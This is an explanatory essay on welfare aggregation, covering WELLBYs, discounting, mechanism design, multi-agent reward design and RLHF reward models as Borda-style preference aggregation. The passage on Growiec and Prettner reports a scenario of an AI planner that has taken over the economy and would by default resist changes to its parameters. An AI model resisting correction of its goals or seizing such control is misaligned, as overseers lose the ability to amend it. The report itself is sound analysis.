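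A WELLBY has the same value for a cleaner as for a banker, which is an advantage over willingness to pay, where some people's answers count for more because they can pay more. But adding up WELLBYs assumes that Ann's 7 means the same as Ben's, and that a rise from 3 to 4 is as large as one from 7 to 8. It also doesn't capture Dina's illiteracy, because she already rates her life at 8. An official who wanted to count her illiteracy as a loss would have to add it separately.

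### Where the formula comes from

The US Constitution refers twice to the "general Welfare" but never defines it. Manski writes that economists have had to write their own welfare functions instead. He calls his own "pragmatic" because it combines guesses about society's values, evidence about what people want, and a concern for keeping the mathematics solvable. He worries that economists' functions are often far from what people value, and that some economists use "a veneer of pragmatism to conflate science with advocacy", choosing functions that justify the policies they already favour.

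Assumptions made for convenience need a different remedy from those made for advocacy. An economist who assumes that everyone has the same tastes to simplify the equations may change her mind when someone shows that this affects the result. If she picked a welfare function to get a particular result, publishing it helps only if others rerun the analysis with a different one.

Manski wants the welfare function to include people's actual views about society as well as their own circumstances. In the formal part of *What is the general Welfare?*, each person's utility can have two components, one for her own situation and one for how opportunities are distributed across the population. The planner adds the averages of the two, so equality counts because citizens care about it, whatever the planner thinks. Suppose one policy gives people an average of 10 from their own lives, but they dislike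 the inequality it causes by an average of 3. Another policy gives them 9 and causes no such dislike. The planner chooses the second, which totals 9 against 7 for the first.

The same method counts the views of citizens who enjoy inequality. Manski accepts that some people may want to discriminate against certain groups, and his planner would include those preferences in the sum. Adler and Decancq allow for removing ("laundering") ethically unappealing preferences, such as sadistic ones. The planner then has to decide which preferences to remove, as with private affairs, but without laundering she may have to act on hatred if enough people share it. Laundering seems less dangerous in clear cases, at least if the planner publishes what she has removed.

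Asking the public takes the judgement out of experts' hands more directly. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) does this for a second exponent, α. While the Circular's e concerns how much utility a person gets from an extra dollar, α concerns how much society should value an extra unit of utility, depending on how well off the person already is. Respondents judged the social value of one more unit for people at seven levels of utility, from 3 to 9. If α is 0, a unit is worth the same at every level, as Bentham thought. If α is 1, a unit for someone at 3 is worth three times as much as one for someone at 9.

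Asking the public is better than letting an economist pick a value for α that makes the algebra easier. But the researchers still choose the form of the function, and a survey can only reach people who are able to reply.

### Who is in the total

Foreigners, future people and animals don't vote in American elections, and official analysis has treated them inconsistently. The 2023 Circular explained when agencies could consider a regulation's effects abroad, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*. Counting effects abroad matters a great deal for greenhouse gases, because most of the people harmed by a warmer climate live outside the country that emitted the gas. Cutting emissions can therefore look worthwhile if the analysis counts everybody but not if it counts only Americans.

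Government analyses account for future people mainly through the *discount rate*, the percentage by which analysts reduce the value of a benefit for each year it is delayed. OMB proposed 1.7% in its draft and settled on 2%. At a constant 2%, a benefit of $1 million a century from now is worth about $138,000 today. At 3% and 7%, the standard rates in the 2003 version, it is worth $52,000 and about $1,150, so at 7% almost nothing that happens in a hundred years affects the result. Analysts can discount future benefits and still treat later people as equally important, because if those people will be richer, an extra dollar will do less for them. The same reasoning supports income weights.

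Animals can't pay for anything, so a cost-benefit analysis counts them only as much as people will pay to protect them. Manski notes that people may disagree about whether the total should include future generations and "other forms of life". Counting each person's view gives animals some weight, but only as much as the people already in the group want to give them.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, raise the same questions about a planner that isn't human. They imagine an AI system that has taken over the main decisions in the economy and maximises human welfare. At each moment its welfare function has the form

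N^ν × u([c₁^μ + c₂^μ + … + c_N^μ]^(1/μ))

where N is the number of people, each c is one person's consumption, and u turns consumption into utility. The parameter μ sets the planner's aversion to inequality and can be at most 1. The parameter ν, between 0 and 1, sets how much the number of people matters.

Suppose two people can consume either 1 and 9 units, or 4 each. If μ is 1, the planner adds up their consumption and picks the unequal split, by 10 to 8. If μ is 0.5, the planner adds the square roots and squares the total, which gives 16 for both splits. If μ is below 0.5, the planner prefers the equal split, and as μ falls towards minus infinity, only the consumption of the person with least counts, as under Rawls's rule.

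Suppose one world has a billion people with a utility of 10 each and another has 20 billion with a utility of 1 each. If a planner ranks the worlds by utility per person multiplied by N^ν, where N is the population, it prefers the smaller world when ν is 0 and the larger when ν is 1, with the switch at about 0.77. Growiec and Prettner point out that a planner able to control population size could go to extremes. It might create an enormous number of people whose lives are barely worth living, or it might keep numbers low by anything from birth control to killing.

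The two parameters aren't entirely separate. The formula adds up consumption instead of averaging it, so a larger population can raise the score even when ν is 0. Dividing the sum by N before taking the root would fix this, and the population example uses that correction. The formula includes only human consumption, so changing the parameters can't make it account for animals.

The planner also discounts future utility itself, at a rate that Growiec and Prettner vary from 0.2% to 5% a year. Over a century, a unit of utility keeps 82% of its value at the lowest rate and less than 1% at the highest. They conclude that the planner's parameters would certainly differ from some people's, so many people could fare badly even if its goals were broadly humane. They also expect such a system to resist changes to its parameters by default, because a planner with different parameters would pursue its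 present goals less well. By contrast, OMB's e of 1.4 had lasted less than fifteen months when a president ordered its removal.

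## Separate decisions under one objective: mechanism design and multi-agent systems from 1971

An official who follows a manual such as Circular A-4 collects facts about everyone and then decides. But people know their own circumstances better than she does, and they may have a reason to lie if their answers affect her decision. Lange's planning board had the same trouble with managers whose costs it couldn't check. In *mechanism design*, a branch of economics, researchers look for rules under which people with different knowledge and interests still produce a good result for the group. Whoever writes such rules gives up control over actions and much of the control over information, but it is less obvious what happens to control over the objective.

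### When only a dictatorship keeps voters honest

Under the Borda count, voters can sometimes make their favourite win by lying about their lower choices. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that almost every voting method has this weakness. The *Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem* covers any rule that picks one winner, without using chance, from voters' rankings of at least three options. If the rule works for every possible set of rankings, each option wins under some of them, and no voter can get a result she prefers by misreporting, then the rule is a dictatorship, in which one voter's favourite always wins.

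As with Arrow's theorem, a group can avoid the result by giving up one of the conditions. In the earlier tax example, where each voter prefers rates closer to her favourite, the group can adopt the median favourite. Suppose five voters want 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The median is 20%, and the voter who wants 30% can't raise it by claiming to want 50%. She can only move it by claiming to want less than 20%, which takes it further from the rate she wants. Majority voting between two options also gives voters no reason to lie. The theorem doesn't show how often lying helps in practice, since a voter usually has to know a lot about how others will vote.

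Money offers another way out, and economists had found it before Gibbard published his proof.

### Charging people for the difference they make

William Vickrey designed an auction on this principle in 1961, and Edward Clarke (in 1971) and Theodore Groves (in 1973) applied it to shared projects. Suppose three households are considering resurfacing a private road. After each pays its share of the cost, the first would be 25 better off, the second 20 better off, and the third, which has no car, 35 worse off. Together they would be 10 better off, but each household knows only its own figure. A majority vote would approve the project even if the third household stood to lose 100. If the households simply stated their gains and losses, each would have a reason to exaggerate.

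Under Clarke's rule, each household reports a number, and the project goes ahead if the total is above zero. A household pays only if its report changes the decision, and it then pays whatever the change costs the others.

- Without the first household, the total would be 20 − 35 = −15 and the project would fail. Its report makes the others 15 worse off, so it pays 15.
- Without the second household, the total would be 25 − 35 = −10, so it pays 10.
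- Without the third household, the total would be 45 and the project would go ahead anyway, so it pays nothing.

The first household can't get the road resurfaced for less by changing its report. Any report above 15 gets the road resurfaced at a price of 15, and any report below 15 stops the project. The road is worth 25 to this household, so it gains 10 by reporting truthfully. If the road were worth only 12, exaggerating could get it resurfaced but would leave the household worse off by 3. The third household could stop the project by claiming a loss of more than 45, but it would then pay 45 to avoid a loss of 35. Honesty is best for each household whatever the others report, so nobody has to guess what the neighbours will do.

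But the rule adds up amounts of money, so it has the same bias against poorer people as unweighted cost-benefit analysis. The third household also gets no compensation.

### Why the money has to leave the group

Clarke's rule collects 25 from the three households for a project with a net gain of 10. If the money goes to an outsider, such as a hospital, the households together end up 15 worse off than if nobody had suggested resurfacing the road. The hospital gains the 25 they pay, but a group that includes everybody has no outsider to pay.

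Sharing the money among the households would give them a reason to lie again. Suppose each gets a third of the 25. The second household can now claim that the road is worth only 11 to it. The project still goes ahead, because 25 + 11 − 35 is 1, and the household's own payment stays at 10. But the first household's payment rises from 15 to 24, which increases the second household's share of the money from 8.3 to 11.3. If the first household also claims only 16, the reported total falls to −8, and the project is rejected even though it was worth having.

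No scheme avoids this problem completely. Green and Laffont (1979), in *Coalition Incentive Compatibility*, start from their earlier proof that any rule that always makes the right decision, and always makes honesty best for each household, must use payments of a form that Groves had described. If the project goes ahead, a household receives the sum of the others' reports plus an amount h, which may depend on the others' reports but not on its own. If the project doesn't go ahead, the household receives only h. A negative amount means that the household pays. In Clarke's version, h is minus the others' total when that total is positive, and zero otherwise.

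Payments of this form can't always add up to zero. Suppose two households each value a project at either +1 or −2, and the project goes ahead only if both report +1. Each household then receives the other's 1, so the payments total 2 plus the two h amounts. In the other three cases, they receive only the h amounts. Now add up the payments across the two cases where the reports match, and separately across the two where they differ. In each pair of cases, each household faces a neighbour's report of +1 once and −2 once, so the h amounts come to the same total. But the matching pair also includes the extra 2, so the payments can't add up to zero in all four cases.

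In a large group the loss may be small compared with the benefits, because one household among a thousand rarely changes the decision. Collusion is harder to prevent. Green and Laffont proved that no choice of h would stop groups of households from manipulating the result, even partly. In the road example, the first two households could agree to report 100 each. Neither report alone would then change the decision, because the other's 100 already outweighs the third household's 35, so neither household would pay anything. They could do this even if the road were worth only 10 to each of them, in which case the three households together would lose 15.

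Laffont and Maskin (1982), in *Nash and dominant strategy implementation*, describe more encouraging results for rules that only have to work in *Nash equilibrium*, where each party is doing the best it can given what the others are doing. Groves and John Ledyard showed in 1977 that games for providing shared goods can have equilibria that leave no room for a Pareto improvement. But households would then have to predict one another's choices correctly, which they don't have to do under Clarke's rule.

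The money is wasted because the households' valuations are private. If everyone knew that the road was worth 25, 20 and −35 to them, the households could sign a contract under which the first pays 21.7, the second pays 16.7 and the third receives 38.3, leaving each about 3.3 ahead. Davoust and Rovatsos (2020), in *Social Contracts for Non-Cooperative Games*, generalise this to any game in which payoffs are known and transferable and the players can predict how the others would act without a contract. In every such game, some contract reaches the highest total without outside money and leaves nobody worse off.

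They also proved that for any objective that differs significantly from the total, there are games in which no such contract produces more than a negligible benefit. Suppose two players left to themselves would get 10 and 0, but could instead have 3 each. The second outcome is better under the minimum rule, but the first player won't agree to give up his 10, and a total of 6 isn't enough to compensate him. Requiring everybody's consent therefore restricts which objectives a designer can pursue, and favours the total over the minimum.

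### Roberts and the weights

Kevin Roberts reached a similar restriction from the requirement of honesty. His theorem of 1979 applies under these conditions:

- There are at least three options, and a finite number of them.
- Each person may attach any money value to any option.
- Every option wins for some set of values.
- A person's satisfaction is the value of the chosen option to her minus whatever she pays.
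- Honest reporting is always best for each person, whatever the others do.

The rule must then choose the option x with the highest value of

k₁v₁(x) + k₂v₂(x) + … + kₙvₙ(x) + c(x),

where each v is one person's reported value, each k is that person's weight, and c(x) is a constant attached to the option. The weights can't be negative and at least one must be above zero. Neither the weights nor the constants may depend on what people report, so the designer has to supply both.

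Suppose a village can turn an empty plot into a park, a library or a car park, and only Ann and Ben care which.

| | Park | Library | Car park | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's value | 10 | 6 | 0 | |
| Ben's value | 0 | 5 | 9 | |
| Equal weights | 10 | 11 | 9 | Library |
| Ben counts twice | 10 | 16 | 18 | Car park |
| Equal weights, 3 added for the park | 13 | 11 | 9 | Park |

With suitable payments, Ann and Ben have no reason to lie under any of the three rules. With equal weights, each pays 4, which is what the other loses by getting the library instead of their favourite. The constant of 3 could stand for the interests of future villagers, who can't report anything. But a designer with a friend in the tarmac business could also add 3 to the car park, and Ann and Ben would still have no reason to lie. The payments keep participants from misleading the designer, but they don't stop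 her from biasing the rule.

The designer can't get the weights from the same reports either. If she gave more weight to people who seemed to feel strongly, the weights would depend on the reports, and under Roberts's conditions somebody could then gain by lying. Harsanyi's earlier theorem started from quite different premises but also led to a weighted sum with unspecified weights. Requiring the rule to treat all options alike removes the constants but not the weights.

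The theorem's conditions are demanding, especially the second. If a seller has one painting and each bidder cares only about getting it, bidders can't assign arbitrary values to every outcome. The seller can then use almost any rule under which raising a bid never hurts the bidder's chances, and with the right payments, honesty will still be each bidder's best strategy. When there are only two options, the rules that make honesty best also include more than weighted sums. The fourth condition excludes people with limited budgets, because someone who values a thing at 100 may be unable to pay 50 for it.

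Even where the theorem doesn't apply, designers usually choose the objective themselves. In *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, Finocchiaro, Abebe and Shirali describe the standard practice for allocating goods. Participants say how much they want each item, and the designer decides "top-down" what the overall allocation should achieve.

### Machines with goals that engineers write

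An engineer who runs a fleet of machines can set each machine's goal, so a machine has no incentive to misreport information unless its reward creates one. The engineer must find goals that produce a good result for the group when each machine acts separately.

She can measure how far short they fall by the *price of anarchy*. Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022), in *D3C*, define it as the total loss in the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total loss, so the best possible value is 1. Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues, in *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives*, give an example in which four drivers travel from S to E through either A or B. The roads from S to A and from B to E are narrow, and each takes ten minutes per car using it. The other two roads always take 45 minutes. With two drivers on each route, everyone takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

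Now the council opens an instant shortcut from A to B. Each driver can save time by taking the narrow road to A, the shortcut, and then the narrow road to E. When all four do this, each narrow road takes 40 minutes and everyone's journey takes 80. No driver can do better by switching alone, because either old route would take 85 minutes. The price of anarchy is 80/65, or about 1.23.

If each driver instead aims to minimise everybody's total time, the jam clears. The total starts at 320 minutes. One driver gives up the shortcut and goes through A, which adds 5 minutes to her journey but takes 10 off each of the others', so the total falls to 295. The others then switch one at a time, bringing it down to 270, 265 and then 260, which is 65 minutes each. Nobody tells any driver which route to take. But this works only because the drivers have adopted a goal that isn't their own, and Kwon and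 colleagues point out that real commuters want to shorten their own journeys, not the city's average.

In a *potential game*, when any agent changes its own action, its gain or loss equals the change in one shared function. *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?* (2017) describes how designers create such games by writing a single welfare function and deriving every agent's utility from it, so that any change that benefits the agent making it raises welfare by the same amount. If the agents have finitely many actions and improve one at a time, they must eventually stop, because welfare can't keep rising forever.

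Giving every agent the whole of the common objective, G, is the simplest way to do this, but it gives each of them a poor signal. An agent in a group of a thousand may do something useful and still see G fall because of what the others did. The *difference reward* removes most of this noise:

Dᵢ = G(all) − G(all without i)

When agent i changes its action, the second term stays the same, so Dᵢ changes by exactly as much as G. *Distributed control and game design* (2019) calls Dᵢ an agent's marginal contribution. Clarke's payments similarly leave each household with the best total with it minus the best total without it. The first household ends up with 25 − 15 = 10, which equals 10 − 0, and the third ends up with −35, which equals 10 − 45.

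Suppose two drones are surveying fields, and G is the total value of the fields with at least one drone. Both drones can reach field A, worth 10. Only the first can reach B, worth 9, and only the second can reach C, worth 1. If both survey A, G is 10 and each drone has a difference reward of zero, because the other would have covered the field anyway. If the first moves to B, its reward rises to 9 and G rises to its maximum of 19.

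But if the second drone moves first, it goes to C and G rises only to 11. Neither drone then has a reason to move alone, because G would fall to 10 if the first left A for B or if the second left C for A. To raise G, they would have to move together. Adrian Vetta proved in 2002 that any equilibrium under difference rewards reaches at least half the best possible welfare if, as here, an agent never adds more to a large group than it would have added to a smaller one. This equilibrium reaches 11 out of 19, or 58%.

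A designer can sometimes increase welfare by giving the agents a goal other than welfare. In *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (2018), each agent's reward is the value of what it covers multiplied by a factor that the designer chooses for each number of agents covering it. Suppose a drone gets the full value of a field if it is alone and 40% if it shares. The second drone now leaves C, where it gets 1, to share A, where it gets 4. This lowers G from 11 to 10. But sharing also cuts the first drone's reward to 4, so it moves to B, and G rises to 19.

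*When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) compares, for a class of welfare functions, the welfare that the best-designed rewards can guarantee with the welfare guaranteed by giving every agent the system's welfare as its own utility. The second drone in the example follows a reward that doesn't include G and briefly makes G worse. The engineer has spread control over actions among the agents, but she now has to write both the objective and the private goals that lead to it.

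Agents can also cooperate well on the wrong objective. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, imagine two driverless cars that can each take a motorway or a beach road. A car scores 6 on the motorway and 2 on the beach road, but sharing the motorway lowers each car's score by 3, and sharing the beach road lowers it by 2. Each car prefers the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and score 3. If one took the beach road, the average would be 4. A common objective would solve this problem, but the scores reflect speed and comfort, and a passenger may want to see the sea, so cars that cooperated perfectly could still maximise the wrong total. Sourbut and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of failure, in which the agent doesn't act as its user wishes.

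### Agents that adjust their own rewards

In 2022, Gemp and colleagues tried to get good collective results without a central coordinator. They argued that a coordinator would have to ask every agent what it wanted, evaluate combinations whose number grows exponentially with the number of agents, and start again whenever the agents' goals changed. They also argued that the whole system would fail if the coordinator broke down.

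Their agents begin by minimising only their own losses, and can then pass parts of those losses to one another. One agent might end up minimising 0.9 of its own loss, 0.3 of a second agent's and 0.5 of a third's. The parts of each agent's loss must add up to the whole, so the group can't make its losses disappear by redefining them. Each agent tries a small random change in how it divides its loss for a while, and moves in the opposite direction if its results get worse. A penalty discourages it from straying far from its original goal. In several test cases, including a traffic network with a harmful shortcut, the method improved results for each agent as well as for the group.

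This disperses control more than a difference reward does, because no designer sets the mixtures. But Gemp and colleagues chose the total loss as the quantity for agents to reduce, derived a second version for the largest single loss, and gave all the agents the same learning rule.

Kwon and colleagues later tried to steer such agents towards other goals, such as equal commuting times or lower carbon emissions. They cite Roberts's theorem to argue that designers can only be sure of achieving weighted sums, and their results show how the difficulty arises for learning agents. In one game, two players each choose a number between 0 and 1. A higher number hurts the player who chooses it and helps the other. By mixing losses, a designer can lead them to any pair of numbers both below or both above 0.5. But she can't get one to choose 0.2 and the other 0.8 unless she lets agents ignore part of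 the losses.

They also found that mixing has no effect if all the agents already share one goal, since any mixture of identical goals is the same goal. A designer can redirect agents with varied goals by changing how much weight each agent gives to the others' goals. To redirect a fleet with a single common goal, somebody has to rewrite that goal, so the power to redirect the fleet is concentrated in whoever can rewrite the goal.

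### A dial between self and group

Language-model agents already come with instructions from their users, and retraining them for every new group would be expensive. Mumcu and Yilmaz (2026), in *Socially-Weighted Alignment*, change only how an agent chooses between possible actions. Each agent picks the action with the highest value of

(1 − s) × its own score + s × the group's average score,

where s is a *social weight* between 0 and 1. At 0 the agent serves only its own user, and at 1 it serves only the group.

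To find out how large s has to be, they analyse n agents that share a limited resource, such as a quota of requests to an online service. An agent gains one point for each unit it uses. Once total demand exceeds capacity, each extra unit also does b points of damage, which all the agents share equally. Since b is greater than 1, the damage outweighs the benefit.

Suppose there are ten agents, b is 4, and the service is already overloaded. An agent that takes one more unit gains 1 and bears 0.4 of the damage, so it comes out 0.6 ahead. The group as a whole loses 3, or 0.3 per agent. With a social weight of s, the agent's incentive to take the unit is

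0.6 × (1 − s) − 0.3 × s = 0.6 − 0.9s,

which reaches zero when s is two-thirds. Below that, every agent keeps demanding more, and at or above it none has a reason to. In general the threshold is (n − b)/(n − 1), which gives 6/9 here.

For a thousand agents with the same b, the threshold is 0.997, so the agents would have to ignore their own users almost entirely. The threshold is this high largely because Mumcu and Yilmaz use the group's average score, and one agent's effect on the average shrinks as the group grows. If the formula used the total instead, the threshold would be one-sixth for ten agents and about a quarter for a thousand. The dial's setting therefore means little until somebody chooses a scale for the group's score.

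They tested the idea with five agents sharing a capacity of 20 units over 20 rounds. They ran the test separately with five small language models from Microsoft, Mistral, Alibaba, Meta and Google. With b at 1.6, the predicted threshold is 0.85. Overload was common at low social weights and became much less common as s approached that value, gradually for some models and abruptly for others. Welfare rose over the same range because the agents kept total demand near capacity instead of cutting it to almost nothing. When they raised b to 3 for Microsoft's model, the predicted threshold dropped to 0.5. The service was persistently overloaded below that value and consistently safe at or above it.

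This is good evidence that a social weight can stop overload, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. Mumcu and Yilmaz tested s only in steps of 0.1. Their simulation also scored an agent's own interest by its demand alone, ignoring its share of the damage, and put the private and group scores on separate scales, so the incentives were not quite those in the proof. The language models suggested possible demands, but a formula scored them and chose among them, so the experiment shows little about whether a model would weigh other people's interests sensibly if it had to judge them itself. Mumcu and Yilmaz acknowledge that a noisy or delayed estimate of the group's welfare could weaken the effect, and that real agents have different roles.

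Their method removes central control over actions, since each agent chooses its own demand. It also removes most central control over information, since an agent needs to know only the group's average demand in past rounds to estimate what the others will do next. The designer keeps control over the objective by writing the group's score and setting s. In the simulation, welfare is total demand minus the damage from overload, so five agents taking 4 units each score no better than one taking all 20. Control over amendment becomes more concentrated, if anything, because the designer can change every agent's behaviour by changing one number, without retraining them. Mumcu and Yilmaz suggest giving larger social weights to agents that can do more harm, such as those able to alter a database, which would give the designer more numbers to set.

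### An objective that the authority cannot write down

All these methods assume that somebody can write G. The manager of a shared-car scheme may recognise a good distribution of cars but be unable to say how much a car near the hospital is worth compared with one near the station. Even if she could, she would struggle to find the best plan, because there are 10⁵⁰ possible ways to place fifty cars in ten districts.

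Bergerault, Maddux and colleagues address both difficulties in *Preference-Based Distributed Welfare Maximization*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. They consider a group of agents coordinated by a central authority, with a welfare function that is unknown or hard to specify. The method learns about welfare from comparisons, like a *duelling bandit*, an algorithm that tries options in pairs and observes only which one is better. It gives the agents utilities that match the welfare function, and each agent then learns separately which action gives it the highest utility. The two kinds of learning alternate, so better knowledge of welfare guides the agents' next choices.

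The agents use *no-regret* learning. An agent's regret is the gap between what it has achieved and what it would have achieved by always taking the best single action. If total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, average regret per round shrinks towards zero. For instance, if total regret is 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000 rounds, the average falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

Bergerault and colleagues prove that their algorithm's regret grows slowly in this sense if the welfare function is *submodular*, meaning that each extra agent adds less when more are already in place. This assumption is reasonable for shared cars, since a second car outside the hospital usually helps less than the first, but it would fail where agents are useful only together, as when two robots have to lift a table. With high probability, average welfare then comes close to at least a fixed fraction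 of the best possible. The fraction depends on the function's *curvature*, or how strongly the returns diminish. If cars never affected one another's usefulness, separate decisions would lose no welfare. Bergerault and colleagues tried the algorithm in a case study of a shared-vehicle system, where vehicles choose which areas to wait in.

This removes central control over actions more fully than giving orders through a formula does, because the authority doesn't need to work out the best joint plan. It doesn't need to write the objective either, but someone still has to make the comparisons, and whoever does has control over the objective. If the manager always prefers the placement with more cars in the busy centre, the agents will learn to neglect the outskirts, although nobody wrote that into their code. She can change the objective later by judging differently. If residents make the comparisons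 instead, they gain some of that control, though the designer still decides whose answers count.

Residents who will use the cars also have a reason to slant their answers, as people may when they rate an AI system's replies during training. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, addresses this problem (VCG stands for Vickrey, Clarke and Groves). Agents may be unable to state their costs as a formula, so the algorithm learns the costs from their preferences and uses Clarke-style payments to give agents a reason to answer honestly. A central planner still allocates the resources, based on the sum of everyone's costs.

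## Training AI on human preferences as a way of aggregating them

The manager of the shared-car scheme could recognise a good distribution of cars but couldn't write a formula for one. Chatbot developers have the same difficulty. Nobody can write down what makes an answer good for every possible question, but most people can read two answers and choose the better one. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) turns these choices into a training objective. Because people often disagree about which answer is better, developers who use RLHF are also aggregating preferences.

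### From comparisons to a trained model

Training starts with a language model that can already write answers and gives each possible answer to a prompt some probability. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Raters read a prompt and two answers, and pick the answer they prefer.
2. Developers fit a *reward model*, which gives each answer a single score r, so that the scores predict the raters' choices as well as possible.
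3. They adjust the language model to give high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

The second step usually relies on the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It assumes that a rater prefers answer y to answer z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where r is an answer's score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if y's score is 1 higher, and to 88% if it is 2 higher. Each comparison adds a loss of log(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the preferred answer's score minus the other answer's score. The loss is large when the preferred answer has the lower score. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the total loss.

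Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a steady job to start a band. Of 100 raters, 60 prefer a cautious answer and 40 prefer an encouraging one. The best-fitting model scores the cautious answer 0.405 higher, because σ(0.405) is 60%. The gap would be the same if every rater chose the cautious answer six times out of ten. The model has one set of scores for everybody, so it treats the 40 raters' opinion as noise in the opinion of one typical person. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call this person a "mythical user" in *Distortion of AI Alignment*.

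The third step can enlarge the majority's advantage. If the original model gave both answers equally often, the trained model gives the cautious one with odds of e^(0.405k) to 1, where k measures how hard the developers push towards high scores. The cautious answer appears 60% of the time when k is 1 and 98% of the time when k is 10, although the raters are still split 60 to 40.

### The reward as a Borda score

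The reward model's score follows the majority when there are only two answers and the Borda rule when there are three or more. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof of this for an idealised case, in which developers know exactly what share of raters prefers one answer to the other in every pair, and the reward model can give every answer any score. The proof's main equation goes back to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

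At the best fit, a small change in y's score no longer reduces the loss. This happens only when the average win rate that the scores predict for y, against answers drawn from the comparison pool, equals y's actual average win rate. The predicted average is

f(r(y)) = the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over the answers z in the pool.

The function f is the same for every answer and increases with the score, so an answer with a higher actual win rate must have a higher score. The average win rate is the Borda score, up to a change of scale. The reward model therefore ranks answers as a Borda count would.

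In the earlier example of the Borda count, three voters ranked the options A, B, C and two ranked them B, C, A. If these are five raters judging three answers, A beats each of the others by three to two, so its average win rate is 60%. B loses to A but beats C unanimously, so it averages 70%. The best-fitting scores put B 0.31 above A and C 1.24 below A. Under these scores, B would beat A 58% of the time, compared with the true 40%, and would beat C 82% of the time, compared with the true 100%. These errors cancel, leaving B's average at 70%, as the proof requires. B therefore gets the highest reward, although most raters rank A first.

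According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers first replace each split vote with the majority's choice, treating the minority's votes as noise. The reward model then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, a method called the *Copeland rule*. Answer A wins both of its contests, so it comes first. Replacing the split votes has therefore changed which answer the chatbot learns to give, even though it looks like data cleaning.

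An answer does well under the Borda rule if raters rank it above many alternatives, even if few of them love it. The rule suits a chatbot that talks to everybody, but it can reward bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Gölz and colleagues note that public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which rank chatbots by users' votes, aggregate preferences in effectively the same way.

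### Near-duplicate answers

A Borda score depends on which other answers are in the comparison pool, and language models tend to produce many versions of the same answer. Suppose the person with the band can get a cautious, an encouraging or a joking answer. Suppose also that 60% of raters prefer the cautious answer to the encouraging one, 60% prefer the cautious answer to the joke, and 75% prefer the encouraging answer to the joke. The cautious answer wins an average of 60% of its comparisons and the encouraging one 57.5%, so the cautious answer gets the highest reward.

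If we add a paraphrase of the joke and raters are evenly split between the two versions, the cautious answer still averages 60%. But the encouraging one now averages (40 + 75 + 75)/3, or 63%, so it ranks first even though no rater has changed their mind.

Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy proposed by Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang, who treat all possible answers as points in a space, pick points at random, and assign each one to the nearest answer in the pool. An answer's weight is its share of the points, so near-duplicates split one share. If the cautious, encouraging and joking answers each get a third of the space, each of the two jokes has a weight of one-sixth, and the cautious answer leads again by 60% to 57.5%. The method works if small changes in an answer cause only small changes in what raters prefer. But the developer still has to decide how to measure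 distance, and "take the tablets" is very close to "don't take the tablets" if she counts the words that differ.

### When the reward contradicts every rater

In practice, a reward model uses one set of adjustable numbers to score all answers, including those nobody has rated. Adjusting the numbers to improve one answer's score also changes the scores of others, so the model can't give every answer the score that fits best. In 2024, Luise Ge and colleagues proved that a reward model with this kind of restriction can score an answer below another that every rater considers worse.

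Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with an example that needs only one rater. For a concrete version, suppose answers differ in detail and warmth, and the rater's utility is the warmth plus one-tenth of the detail.

| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Rater's utility | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
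| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 | −0.01 |

The reward must also be a weighted sum of detail and warmth, and the squares of the two weights must sum to 1, so a larger weight on one leaves less for the other. Two of the three comparisons are between A and an answer with far less detail, so training reduces the loss most by putting almost all the weight on detail. The fitted reward then ranks B above C, although the rater prefers C.

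With several raters, nobody has to impose a limit on the weights, because disagreement keeps them small. If some raters prefer y to z and others prefer z to y, a large gap between the two scores fits their preferences badly, whichever score is higher.

A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail if the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree. They prove the same for a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable limits on its parameters. Both failures can occur with just three raters and two features.

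Hollender and Kraiczy had more success with changing the data. Training never reverses a unanimous preference if the reward is a weighted sum of features, at least two raters differ, and the differences between compared answers all have the same length and cover every direction evenly. Training can still go against a majority, but they doubt that this is always a fault. If 51% of raters want one set of weights and 49% another, a rule that always follows the majority would give the smaller group no influence, and its result would flip if a few people changed their minds.

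All of these failures involve carefully placed answers, so the proofs don't show how often real reward models contradict a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy only conjecture that the same problem affects deeper networks and the transformers behind chatbots. Thousands of raters will also rarely be unanimous. The result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as the helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that Anthropic has asked raters to judge. A reward model could then favour an answer that is worse by all three standards, which would be hard to defend no matter who drafted the principles.

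### What a win rate leaves out

Even if the raters were unanimous and the fit were perfect, the model would leave out how much each rater cares. For example, two populations might compare answers A and B, with the Bradley-Terry model correctly describing each person's choices. Each person's utility gap is how much better A is for them than B.

| | Utility gap | Chance of choosing A | Share choosing A overall | Average gap |
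|---|---|---|---|---|
| First population: everyone | +0.405 | 60% | 60% | +0.405 |
| Second population: 75% of people | +1.37 | 80% | | |
| Second population: 25% of people | −5 | 0.7% | | |
| Second population: everyone | | | 60% | −0.22 |

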